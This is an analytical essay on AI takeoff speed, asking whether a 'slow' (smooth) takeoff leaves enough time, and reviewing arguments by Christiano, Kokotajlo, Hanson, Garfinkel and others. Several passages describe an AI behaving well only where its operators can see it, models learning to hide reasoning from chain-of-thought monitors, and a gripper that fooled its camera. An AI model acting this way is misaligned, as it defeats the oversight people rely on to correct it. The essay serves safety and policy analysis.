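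### What gradual progress doesn't solve

Christiano did not think any of this made the outcome safe. He warned that the whole process would take only a few years in a rapidly changing world, and that "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance."

AI will change the world that people are preparing for, which makes preparation harder. Davidson expects a slower takeoff to leave more time for weaker AI to shift the balance of power between countries, or between attackers and defenders in computer security. He suggests that building general influence might therefore be more useful than making specific plans.

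Attention may not produce the right response either. Yudkowsky, in his exchange with Christiano, accepted that people had in some sense panicked about Covid, but said they had panicked in their own way. Politicians never discussed the measures he thought obvious, and once the rich countries had most of their vaccines, nobody scrambled to build more vaccine factories. A frightened public may therefore not demand the policies experts favour. Warnings can still help, since governments did far more about Covid than they would have without any sign of danger.

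He also doubted that lessons from weak systems would carry over to strong ones. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he imagined an AI that only partly understood its situation and learned to avoid actions that its operators would notice and dislike. Most operators would congratulate themselves on having a well-behaved AI, although it had only learned to avoid the bad behavior they could see.

OpenAI argues for learning from experience in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two views of progress. In the first, AGI arrives suddenly, and the only way to practise is to treat present systems with more caution than they seem to need, as the company did in 2019 when it held back GPT-2. In the second, progress is continuous, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing models helps. The company concedes that lessons from earlier models are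 "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, replied in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that OpenAI's plan depends on unproven assumptions and that the company should take responsibility for proving them.

Continuous progress doesn't determine how quickly a company should release its models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the company's account of GPT-2 and says the model's staged release already followed the gradual approach. A company can believe progress is continuous and still hold a model back while studying it.

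Lessons learned during gradual progress can stop applying as models change. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, about two years after it released its first reasoning model. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. The company has to supervise those messages, and doing so may teach a model to hide things. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it out. Pachocki hopes to repair the method or combine it with monitors that read a model's internal activity. Gradual progress gave OpenAI time to discover the method and notice it weakening, but the company still has to find a replacement before it needs one.

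An early reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that a slow takeoff may be harder in one respect. If a single safe AI arrives suddenly, its strongest opponents are people, and it only has to stop them from building an unsafe AI. In a slow takeoff, safe superintelligent systems may have to compete with unsafe ones, and any precaution that made a safe system less capable would put it at a disadvantage. Christiano agreed that neither kind of takeoff was strictly easier, since some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast.

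### Can one project still pull ahead?

Many people took Christiano's view to mean that no project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, because rivals would always have systems nearly as good. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that one project might still gain such an advantage.

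Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He admitted that he was not a historian. If he was right, a 30-year lead would have been decisive at those times. The equivalent lead would be 3 years if progress were 10 times faster, and about 4 months if it were 100 times faster.

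| Lead over the nearest rival | Worth, if progress is 10 times faster | Worth, if progress is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |

Kokotajlo thought a one-year lead was normal in technology. In his scenario, the lead shrinks to six months during the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but his own multiplier of 10 to 100 gives 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would therefore reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

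Kokotajlo also explained how a project could keep its lead. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on humans and their institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. A company with rich investors could also keep its best ideas to itself for years without selling anything. He put the chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more, even in Christiano's kind of takeoff.

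Christiano's essay had compared the same things and reached a different conclusion. He wrote that a 12-month lead might well be decisive, but that in a world moving that fast, gaining one would be about as hard as getting aeroplanes 30 years before anyone else.

Kokotajlo later withdrew his main argument, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where the initials stand for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. The two are related by

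lead in years = secret ideas the leader holds / new ideas a rival gains each year

Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 10 a year, so the lead is three years. If the rival starts to gain 100 a year and the leader is still 30 ideas ahead, the lead falls to under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 ideas that its rival lacks.

If every project kept all its ideas secret, the leader would keep its lead in time automatically, because a project with more ideas finds new ones faster. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in time shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through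 the takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the 20th century, which is close to what Christiano had said about aeroplanes.

Kokotajlo thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still be far enough ahead to win. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight the American government if it could use advanced technology to gain control of that government through lobbying and other kinds of persuasion.

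The answer therefore depends on how much research is secret and how widely it is spread. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because that evidence could help other developers, which suggests that much of the important work is no longer public. But Pachocki thinks progress in algorithms tends to follow access to computing power, so a rival with as many chips may soon find the same ideas. If he is right, a company would find it hard to keep a long lead by secrecy alone.

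### Calendar years and economic doublings

People can also measure the time they have to prepare by how much the economy grows during it. An early reader of Christiano's essay suggested asking separately how large a lead a project needs and how long people have to solve the safety problem. The reader proposed answering each question in both calendar time and doublings of the economy. Christiano thought these distinctions were useful.

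The difference is large. For the takeoff in which output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, someone who counts doublings could say that people would have 66 years' worth of time to prepare, and someone with a calendar would say seven. Which of them is right depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If a task takes T years today and AI does a share p of it k times as fast, the new duration is

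T × (1 − p + p/k)

The table applies this to tasks that take ten years today, assuming AI makes part of each task ten times as fast. The shares are rough guesses for illustration.

| Task | Share AI speeds up | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developing software to monitor AI | 90% | 1.9 |
| Testing a medicine on patients | 50% | 5.5 |
| Negotiating a treaty | 10% | 9.1 |

In a seven-year takeoff, the monitoring software would be ready early, but the treaty would not be ready before the takeoff ended. A five-year takeoff would include one or two American presidential elections, no matter how many times the economy doubled. Legislators could read and draft faster with AI, but they would still need to persuade their colleagues and voters.

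Even research would not speed up exactly in step with the economy. Safety researchers need computing power for their experiments and have to compete for it with colleagues who want better models. Pachocki also notes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to measure. Whether a model has good values is among the hardest things to measure, so AI may speed up safety research less than research on making models more capable.

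If safety and capabilities research both went ten times faster, safety would be no further ahead relative to capabilities than before. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it was important for safety to progress faster relative to capabilities. In 2026, Pachocki still thought that progress in alignment might not outpace progress in intelligence by enough.

In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) recognise that the two kinds of work move at different speeds. They think researchers need AI's help to make fast progress on alignment, and that faster technical progress makes human judgment and public coordination more important. They want an international organisation that could slow the most advanced AI development when necessary, so that safety and society can keep up. But governments have usually needed years to set up such bodies.

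### Starting soon and going slowly

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has long argued that the safest course is to start soon and advance gradually. The fullest case for this is *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), by two people who had no contact with OpenAI's leaders and did not fully accept the argument. Besides the point that a pause could leave idle computing power for some project to exploit all at once, they give two main reasons.

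Companies could coordinate more easily in 2023 than they could later. There were only a handful of leading developers, all Western, and most of them took the risks seriously. Training also needed so much computing power that everyone knew who was doing it.

A second argument is that a month during the takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly, governments tend to act only after they have seen a problem, and the public can learn to live with AI and defend itself. It could therefore make sense to let the takeoff start sooner if that made it last longer.

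A commenter on the post guessed that if developers stopped improving algorithms for six months, they would lose about three months during the takeoff, because algorithms and hardware contribute about equally to progress and hardware would keep advancing. On this guess, not pausing is better only if a month during the takeoff is worth more than twice as much as a month now. Another commenter thought it was worth ten times as much for alignment research. A tenfold difference is harder to believe for a treaty, which takes about as many months to negotiate whenever the talks begin. Negotiators may be keener once they have seen powerful AI, but they can use a long wait to build institutions before it arrives.

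The simplest objection is that nobody can choose a slow takeoff. Another commenter argued that its speed depends mostly on the technology and that companies can do little except make it start sooner. One of the post's two writers agreed that nobody could simply choose one, but expected important players in AI to act as though this path were the safest, whether or not it was. The case also assumes that a company can use up idle computing power without creating demand for more. OpenAI's experience suggests otherwise. Pachocki says that it sought far more computing power than it had planned once it saw what larger models could do.

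A second objection concerns coordination. A commenter on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a copy of Altman's essay on a forum for AI safety researchers, thought an early start might help companies cooperate if they seriously tried to, but that OpenAI had brought AGI closer and sped up the race by releasing ChatGPT. The commenter suspected that Altman was rationalising what he wanted to do anyway. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared the essay to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

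*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that a longer wait would also let people use existing AI throughout the economy, which could improve government decisions before the most dangerous period begins. More people could misuse it too, but the post argues that the benefits would be larger. Kokotajlo now favours delay. Lawfare describes a proposal by him and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to put off superintelligence by being very open with each other about their AI research.

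In its 2023 essay, OpenAI expected that even a takeoff that began slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages. If so, most of the time to prepare would come while AI was still weak, leaving the least time when systems most resembled the dangerous ones. The plan would work only if developers could slow down near the end.

In September 2026 Altman backed Amodei's call to pace AI development and said the cost would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Elon Musk agreed, so the heads of three rival companies had endorsed the same idea within days. This is some evidence that a small group can coordinate. But Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, and President Trump said slowing down was unnecessary and would endanger America's lead, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO详谈放慢AI发展脚步原因* (2026) reported.

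On 30 November Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI, and Altman called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks models can complete grows by about 30% in six weeks and 9% in 14 days. Anthropic adopted both measures voluntarily, and neither binds its competitors.

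## Do critics who drop the fast takeoff, and the urgency with it, confuse two senses of "slow"?

A gradual takeoff would let people learn from weak AI systems before strong ones arrive, so anyone who stops expecting a sudden leap has some reason to worry less. Some critics go further and conclude that nothing about AI risk is urgent. In steps, the reasoning would be:

1. The case for urgent action on AI risk assumed a sudden takeoff.
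2. AI will advance without sudden jumps, so the takeoff will be slow.
3. A slow takeoff leaves ample time to respond.
4. So there is no urgency.

The meaning of "slow" changes between steps 2 and 3. Evidence that AI improves without jumps supports a smooth takeoff, but there is ample time only if the takeoff is long. A smooth takeoff can finish in five years, which is less time than the EU took to get its current powers over general-purpose models.

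The first step also has a gap. If a sudden takeoff was one argument for urgency, giving it up does not refute any others. Christiano expected gradual progress and still feared that people would fail to prepare.

"Ample time" is a comparison:

years until AI becomes dangerous > years people need to prepare

A critic can defend this inequality without confusing "smooth" with "long". They might argue, rightly or wrongly, that AI is far off, that its effects will take decades to spread, or that people need little time because they can fix problems as they appear.

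### Critics who slide from "smooth" to "long"

The clearest cases are people who noticed their own mistake. The early reader of Christiano's essay had taken "slow takeoff" to mean that ordinary institutions would cope. A commenter under *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recalled taking the phrase as "a reason for optimism because there's time to fix things". These people followed the debate closely, so newcomers are probably more likely to misread the phrase.

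The inference also appears in public argument. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI into chains of premises and conclusions. One premise is almost exactly step 3: without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe, debate and respond. The wording may not be any guest's own, because the models also filled in premises that speakers left unstated. About three-quarters of the 1,943 conclusions rested on at least one of those. Speakers also left about 40% of their definitions unstated, so a word like "slow" could easily change meaning without anyone noticing.

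David Sacks came close to the full inference in August 2025, when he was the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto. He wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" because they relied on a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a superintelligence. Instead, the leading models performed about equally well and companies kept overtaking each other, which he thought should be impossible in a rapid takeoff. The economist Tyler Cowen reproduced the post on Marginal Revolution in *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

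Sacks's evidence counts against one company breaking away from the rest. It doesn't show how fast the whole group is moving, because five companies can overtake each other at any speed. The length of task that the best models can complete kept doubling every few months while several companies were competing for the lead.

Sacks never said that the takeoff would last decades, and he warned that the situation "could change". His main fear was a monopoly that joined corporate and state power, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. His evidence for that narrower point was good, but he overreached when he treated it as an answer to apocalyptic predictions in general. Fortune (2025) stretched the post further by presenting competition between companies as one of four reasons why AI's impact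 on the economy was "just fine". Sacks did argue separately, about jobs, that models still needed careful prompting and people to check their work.

Cowen agreed with Sacks and added that GPT-5, which he liked, did not suggest that the extreme scenarios, destructive or utopian, were correct. Cotra links to an earlier post of his, which calls the takeoff "relatively slow", as an example of the view that AI might add half a percentage point to annual growth. Cowen means that the change will take a long time, so he is making a forecast and not confusing the two senses of "slow". Someone else could say the same thing out of confusion, and the way to tell is to ask how many years the speaker has in mind.

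Critics of Bostrom run a similar risk because of how he divided his scale. They point out that even a superintelligence would need laboratories, factories, raw materials and permits, and could not get them all in an afternoon. This is a strong argument against a takeoff lasting minutes or days. But Bostrom's next category covers months or years, so a critic who has ruled out a takeover within a week has not ruled out one within three years.

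### Critics who expect a long wait

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the fast takeoff and worry less about how quickly models improve because they think society adopts technology slowly. They wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that effects "will be slow and gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Here "slow" means that the change takes a long time, and they argue for that claim directly.

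They support this distinction between ability and effect with Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 looks like*. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. One forecast proves little, but it shows that someone can predict AI's progress correctly and still be wrong about its effects.

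Their argument is weakest in its choice of how far ahead to look. Because they reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, they see no need to look beyond the world they describe, in which AI is already far more advanced than it is now. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Factories began to use electric motors about a century after the first steam-powered mills. If a comparable change took five years, people would still be preparing for the mills when the motors arrived. The advice is therefore sound only if the transition is long, so critics have to show either that AI will spread faster than the argument assumes or that it can do great harm before it spreads.

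Moll and Imas, who argue from growth economics, forecast growth of 4% to 5% but expect AI's abilities to keep exploding. That forecast is no reason to think AI is safe, and they do not offer it as one. Jones, whose weak-links argument they share, thinks weak links "may actually speed up the risks" while they delay the benefits. A hostile user with an AI that is superhuman at programming could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, and damage to one link can do great harm.

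The formula from Korinek and colleagues' scenarios shows how lopsided this is. Suppose a sector accounts for 5% of spending. If AI makes its output unlimited, the whole economy grows by a factor of

1 / 0.95 = 1.05

which is a gain of 5%. If an attack cuts the sector's output by 90%, the factor is

1 / (0.95 + 0.05/0.1) = 0.69

which is a loss of 31%. Somebody who expects weak links to hold growth down therefore has a reason to take cyberattacks more seriously.

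### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson's argument differs from the suspect inference, though it looks the most like it. In 2017 he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the best argument for worrying about AI risk so early was still a scenario called "foom". By this he meant that one small team's AI would become more powerful than the rest of the world within hours to months. He thought this unlikely, and concluded that work on AI risk was worth much less at that point than people supposed.

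But Hanson's own growth model has the economy doubling every month or faster after the next great transition, so he can hardly have assumed that a takeoff without foom would be leisurely. He thought there was time because AI was far away, at least a century and perhaps several, as he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to solve nuclear war or social media addiction. He argued that people should build up a field of research shortly before they need it, because by then they will know more and have more resources.

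Hanson argues that smooth progress does give people more time, because it makes the date of arrival easier to predict. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one sudden breakthrough, it has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving each year. If it depends on a great many small steps, the date is much more certain, and Hanson suggested it might vary by about 10% either way. The table treats that 10% as a standard deviation and repeats the calculation for an average wait of five years.

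| Average wait | Chance that AI arrives within | One sudden breakthrough | Many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 10 years | 5% | almost zero |
| 5 years | 6 years | 74% | 98% |

Smooth progress makes an early surprise less likely when AI is far away, as Hanson said, but once AI is close it makes a late arrival less likely, so the same argument becomes a reason to hurry.

Hanson's date was the weak part of his argument. In 2019 he saw nothing to distinguish the current AI boom from earlier ones, and that judgement has not held up. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Anyone who accepts a date near that should conclude, by Hanson's own rule, that it is time to build the field.

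His other defence is that society already controls organisations more powerful than any individual, through law, competition, social norms and politics. He asked why these would not work for AI. One reason is that they run at human speed. In an economy that doubles every month, output would double 24 times during a two-year lawsuit, growing nearly 17-million-fold. Courts might use AI to work faster, but Hanson would have to show that they could keep up. Hanson (2022) returned to the question in *Why not wait on AI risk?* and remarked that it seemed years since others in the debate had engaged with him on it.

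### A dispute about facts

Cotra thinks most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is "secretly still mostly about timelines". A decade ago, people argued about whether AGI was more than a century away or might come within 20 years. Now even people who doubt the risk often expect AGI within five or ten years, and at least one thinks it has already arrived. The two sides still disagree about when AI will transform the physical world, but this is harder to see because they agree that powerful AI is near.

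If she is right, clearing up the word "slow" will not settle much, because people who agree on what it means can still make forecasts that are decades apart. In a conversation published by the research institute Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who wrote the catalogue of takeoff definitions, asked each other when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil said in about 35 years and Barnett in 10 to 15. Coey describes an even wider gap between AI executives, who expect large effects within decades or even years, and economists whose papers suggest that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100.

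Koçak and colleagues found the same thing in the podcasts. They paired each optimistic conclusion about extinction risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. The speakers mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. Differences over definitions mattered much more in the debate about AI companions. But podcast guests tend to be experts, and policymakers who have just heard the term "slow takeoff" may be more easily confused.

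Wording still causes some confusion, but the ambiguous word may be "AGI" rather than "slow". In a footnote, Cotra says that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to mean something milder by it, which makes their takeoffs sound longer than they are. Suppose two people both expect AI that can do most office work in 2027, AI that matches the best experts at everything in 2045, and an unrecognisable world in 2047. If one calls the 2027 system AGI and the other reserves the term for the 2045 system, the first will describe a 20-year takeoff and the second a two-year takeoff, although their forecasts are the same.

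### Can a gradual technology still be extraordinary?

A 2026 essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to a different step in Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. It grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, and that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the job market of 2035. But it denies that this puts AI in the same class as electricity, because slow adoption reveals something about the institutions that adopt a technology and little about the technology itself. It argues that the transformation "can be slow and still be categorically different" from earlier ones, because earlier tools helped people think, whereas AI could do the thinking for them.

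The essay's best example is chess. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov, the world champion, would beat IBM's Deep Blue six games to none. Kasparov won four points to two, then lost the rematch in 1997. He went on to promote teams of one person and one computer, which he said could beat the strongest computer playing alone. By about 2013, according to the essay, the person no longer improved the team's play.

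Computers improved at chess over decades and ended up far better than any human player, so gradual progress can still take a technology very far. But chess players had those decades to adjust. The example supports the claim that AI could be extraordinary, but it doesn't show whether anybody needs to hurry.

The essay's criticism also only partly applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's position. They recommend treating AI as people have treated other powerful general-purpose technologies, and say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They also expect AI's effects to be profound and hard to predict. The disagreement is over whether that treatment would be enough for a technology that can replace human thought. Neither side's point about adoption can settle this.

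### Critics who trust in correction

Ben Garfinkel doubted that AI would take off suddenly but kept much of the concern about it. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk to the effective altruism movement, he described the standard disaster story, in which one AI system makes a massive leap in ability, its makers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal so single-mindedly that nobody can stop it. He saw no clear reason to expect such a leap. He also thought the story had the order wrong, since researchers usually train a system towards a goal while it is still weak and let it grow more capable from there.

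Accidents of this kind were one of three dangers Garfinkel considered. AI might also make war between great powers more likely, or people might make bad decisions about the design or governance of AI that later generations could not undo. Neither danger depends on one system leaping ahead, so on his account the case for urgency did not rest entirely on a sudden takeoff. He thought researchers had studied the danger of war too little to know how worried to be, and that truly irreversible decisions about AI were probably unlikely any time soon. He was still fairly optimistic about the value of work on AI safety and governance, partly because fewer than a hundred people were doing it with the long-term future in mind.

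Garfinkel developed the point two years later in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He contrasts the "brain in a box", a human-like mind that appears without warning, with a "smooth expansion", in which AI can do a few more tasks each year, across a wider range and over longer stretches of time. In that case, by the time one system can do everything a person can, other systems will already do most things better. People would see problems coming by extrapolating from trends, and would meet small failures before large ones.

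Garfinkel's example was a robotic gripper, trained in simulation, that learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be doing its job. He thought that any tendency to deceive would show up first in crude forms like this, which people would notice and learn from. He accepted that advance warning "definitely doesn't completely resolve the issue", since governments know about climate change and still do too little. But he thought people were much better off knowing how the climate would change than waking up one day to find it different.

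Garfinkel suggested that the length of time over which AI systems can act might increase smoothly, and METR has since measured that kind of increase. But the length of task is now growing about tenfold a year. Garfinkel said that, with smooth progress, nobody would wake up to find computers 10,000 times faster overnight. At METR's rate, a 10,000-fold increase in task length would take about four years.

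This matters because Garfinkel did not claim that gradual change is safe at any speed. He assumed that AI becomes gradually more general and that "the world doesn't just radically transform over a short period of time". Smoothness alone does not guarantee the last part. For people to correct mistakes along the way,

time from the first visible failure to an irreversible one > time to notice, understand and fix the problem, and get others to adopt the fix

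Smooth progress makes it more likely that there will be visible failures. It does nothing to lengthen the time between them.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is more confident that people can correct problems as they arise. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he argued that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. For example, people's own AI assistants would work like spam filters, blocking other AIs' attempts to manipulate their users. He also expected breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, answers that people could not recover from extinction. According to Koçak and colleagues, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree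 on what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

An opponent of LeCun or Garfinkel has to show that some failures will stay hidden until they are disastrous, or that AI will improve faster than people can fix it. Saying that five years is short is not enough. OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning has weakened within about two years, which is some evidence for the second claim.

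### Mistakes on the other side

A critic who confuses the two meanings of "slow" has given no good reason to expect a long takeoff, but the takeoff could still be long.

Defenders of urgency can also draw too much from a definition. They often point out that even a "slow" takeoff would be very fast, and Sarma and colleagues likewise describe Christiano's version as "still extremely rapid by historical standards". It is rapid because Christiano drew his line at a four-year doubling, a choice not based on any observation of AI. His definition describes how fast a takeoff would be if one happened, but his test depends on which of two events comes first, so it gives no answer if neither ever happens.

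To forecast one, a defender has to estimate something like

chance of a four-year doubling = chance that AI can replace most labour × chance that growth then reaches 19% a year

This assumes that nothing else could make the world economy grow so fast. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed gave a 14% chance to a scenario of very capable AI by 2030, and their typical forecast for growth in that scenario was 3.5%. For someone with those views, the product is close to zero. Growth theory and measurements of AI progress might give them a reason to raise it, but repeating the definition does not. Cotra avoids the mistake by drawing three lines on her graph, for a fast takeoff, a slow takeoff and no takeoff, and treating the choice between them as the open question.

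Defenders also sometimes treat speed as a danger in itself. 4G mobile networks reached the average country about two years after the first one opened, and nobody regards that as a narrow escape. A rapid takeoff that cured diseases and harmed no one would be good news. Speed matters because it leaves less time to deal with a danger that some other argument has to establish. As a rough formula,

chance of disaster = chance of a serious problem × chance that people fail to fix it in time

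Suppose that speeding up a takeoff raises the chance of failing to fix a serious problem from 10% to 50%. If the chance of such a problem arising is 20%, the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 10%. If the chance of such a problem is 1%, the chance of disaster rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. A defender who talks only about speed has estimated the chance of failing to fix a serious problem but not the chance that one arises.

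A large change also doesn't necessarily give people much chance to influence it. Garfinkel asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make the Industrial Revolution turn out better in the long run, and doubted that there was much. Someone who says AI will be as important as industry, and arrive faster, still has to name something people can do now that will make a lasting difference.

Garfinkel also warned against "justification drift", in which a community's concern stays the same while its reasons change, which would be a sign of motivated reasoning. Moving from a sudden takeoff to a gradual one without becoming less worried looks like a case of it. A fair test is whether the new reasons would persuade somebody who had never believed the old ones. Christiano's reasons probably pass, because he argued for gradual progress against people who expected a leap, and his worries depend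 on competition and lack of preparation. But anyone who used to worry because of a sudden takeoff, and now worries just as much without it, should be able to say what replaced it. Hanson wanted to ask people who think AI risk is large what share of those who agree with them do so for the same reasons.

Defenders who call a five-year transition "slow" are partly responsible when others misunderstand them. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson avoids the term partly because a "slow takeoff" can be fast. If a gradual takeoff and a sudden one reach the same level at the same time, the "slow" world has more powerful AI at every earlier date. A minister who hears that the takeoff will probably be slow can't tell this from the word, and will probably plan for a transition that takes decades.
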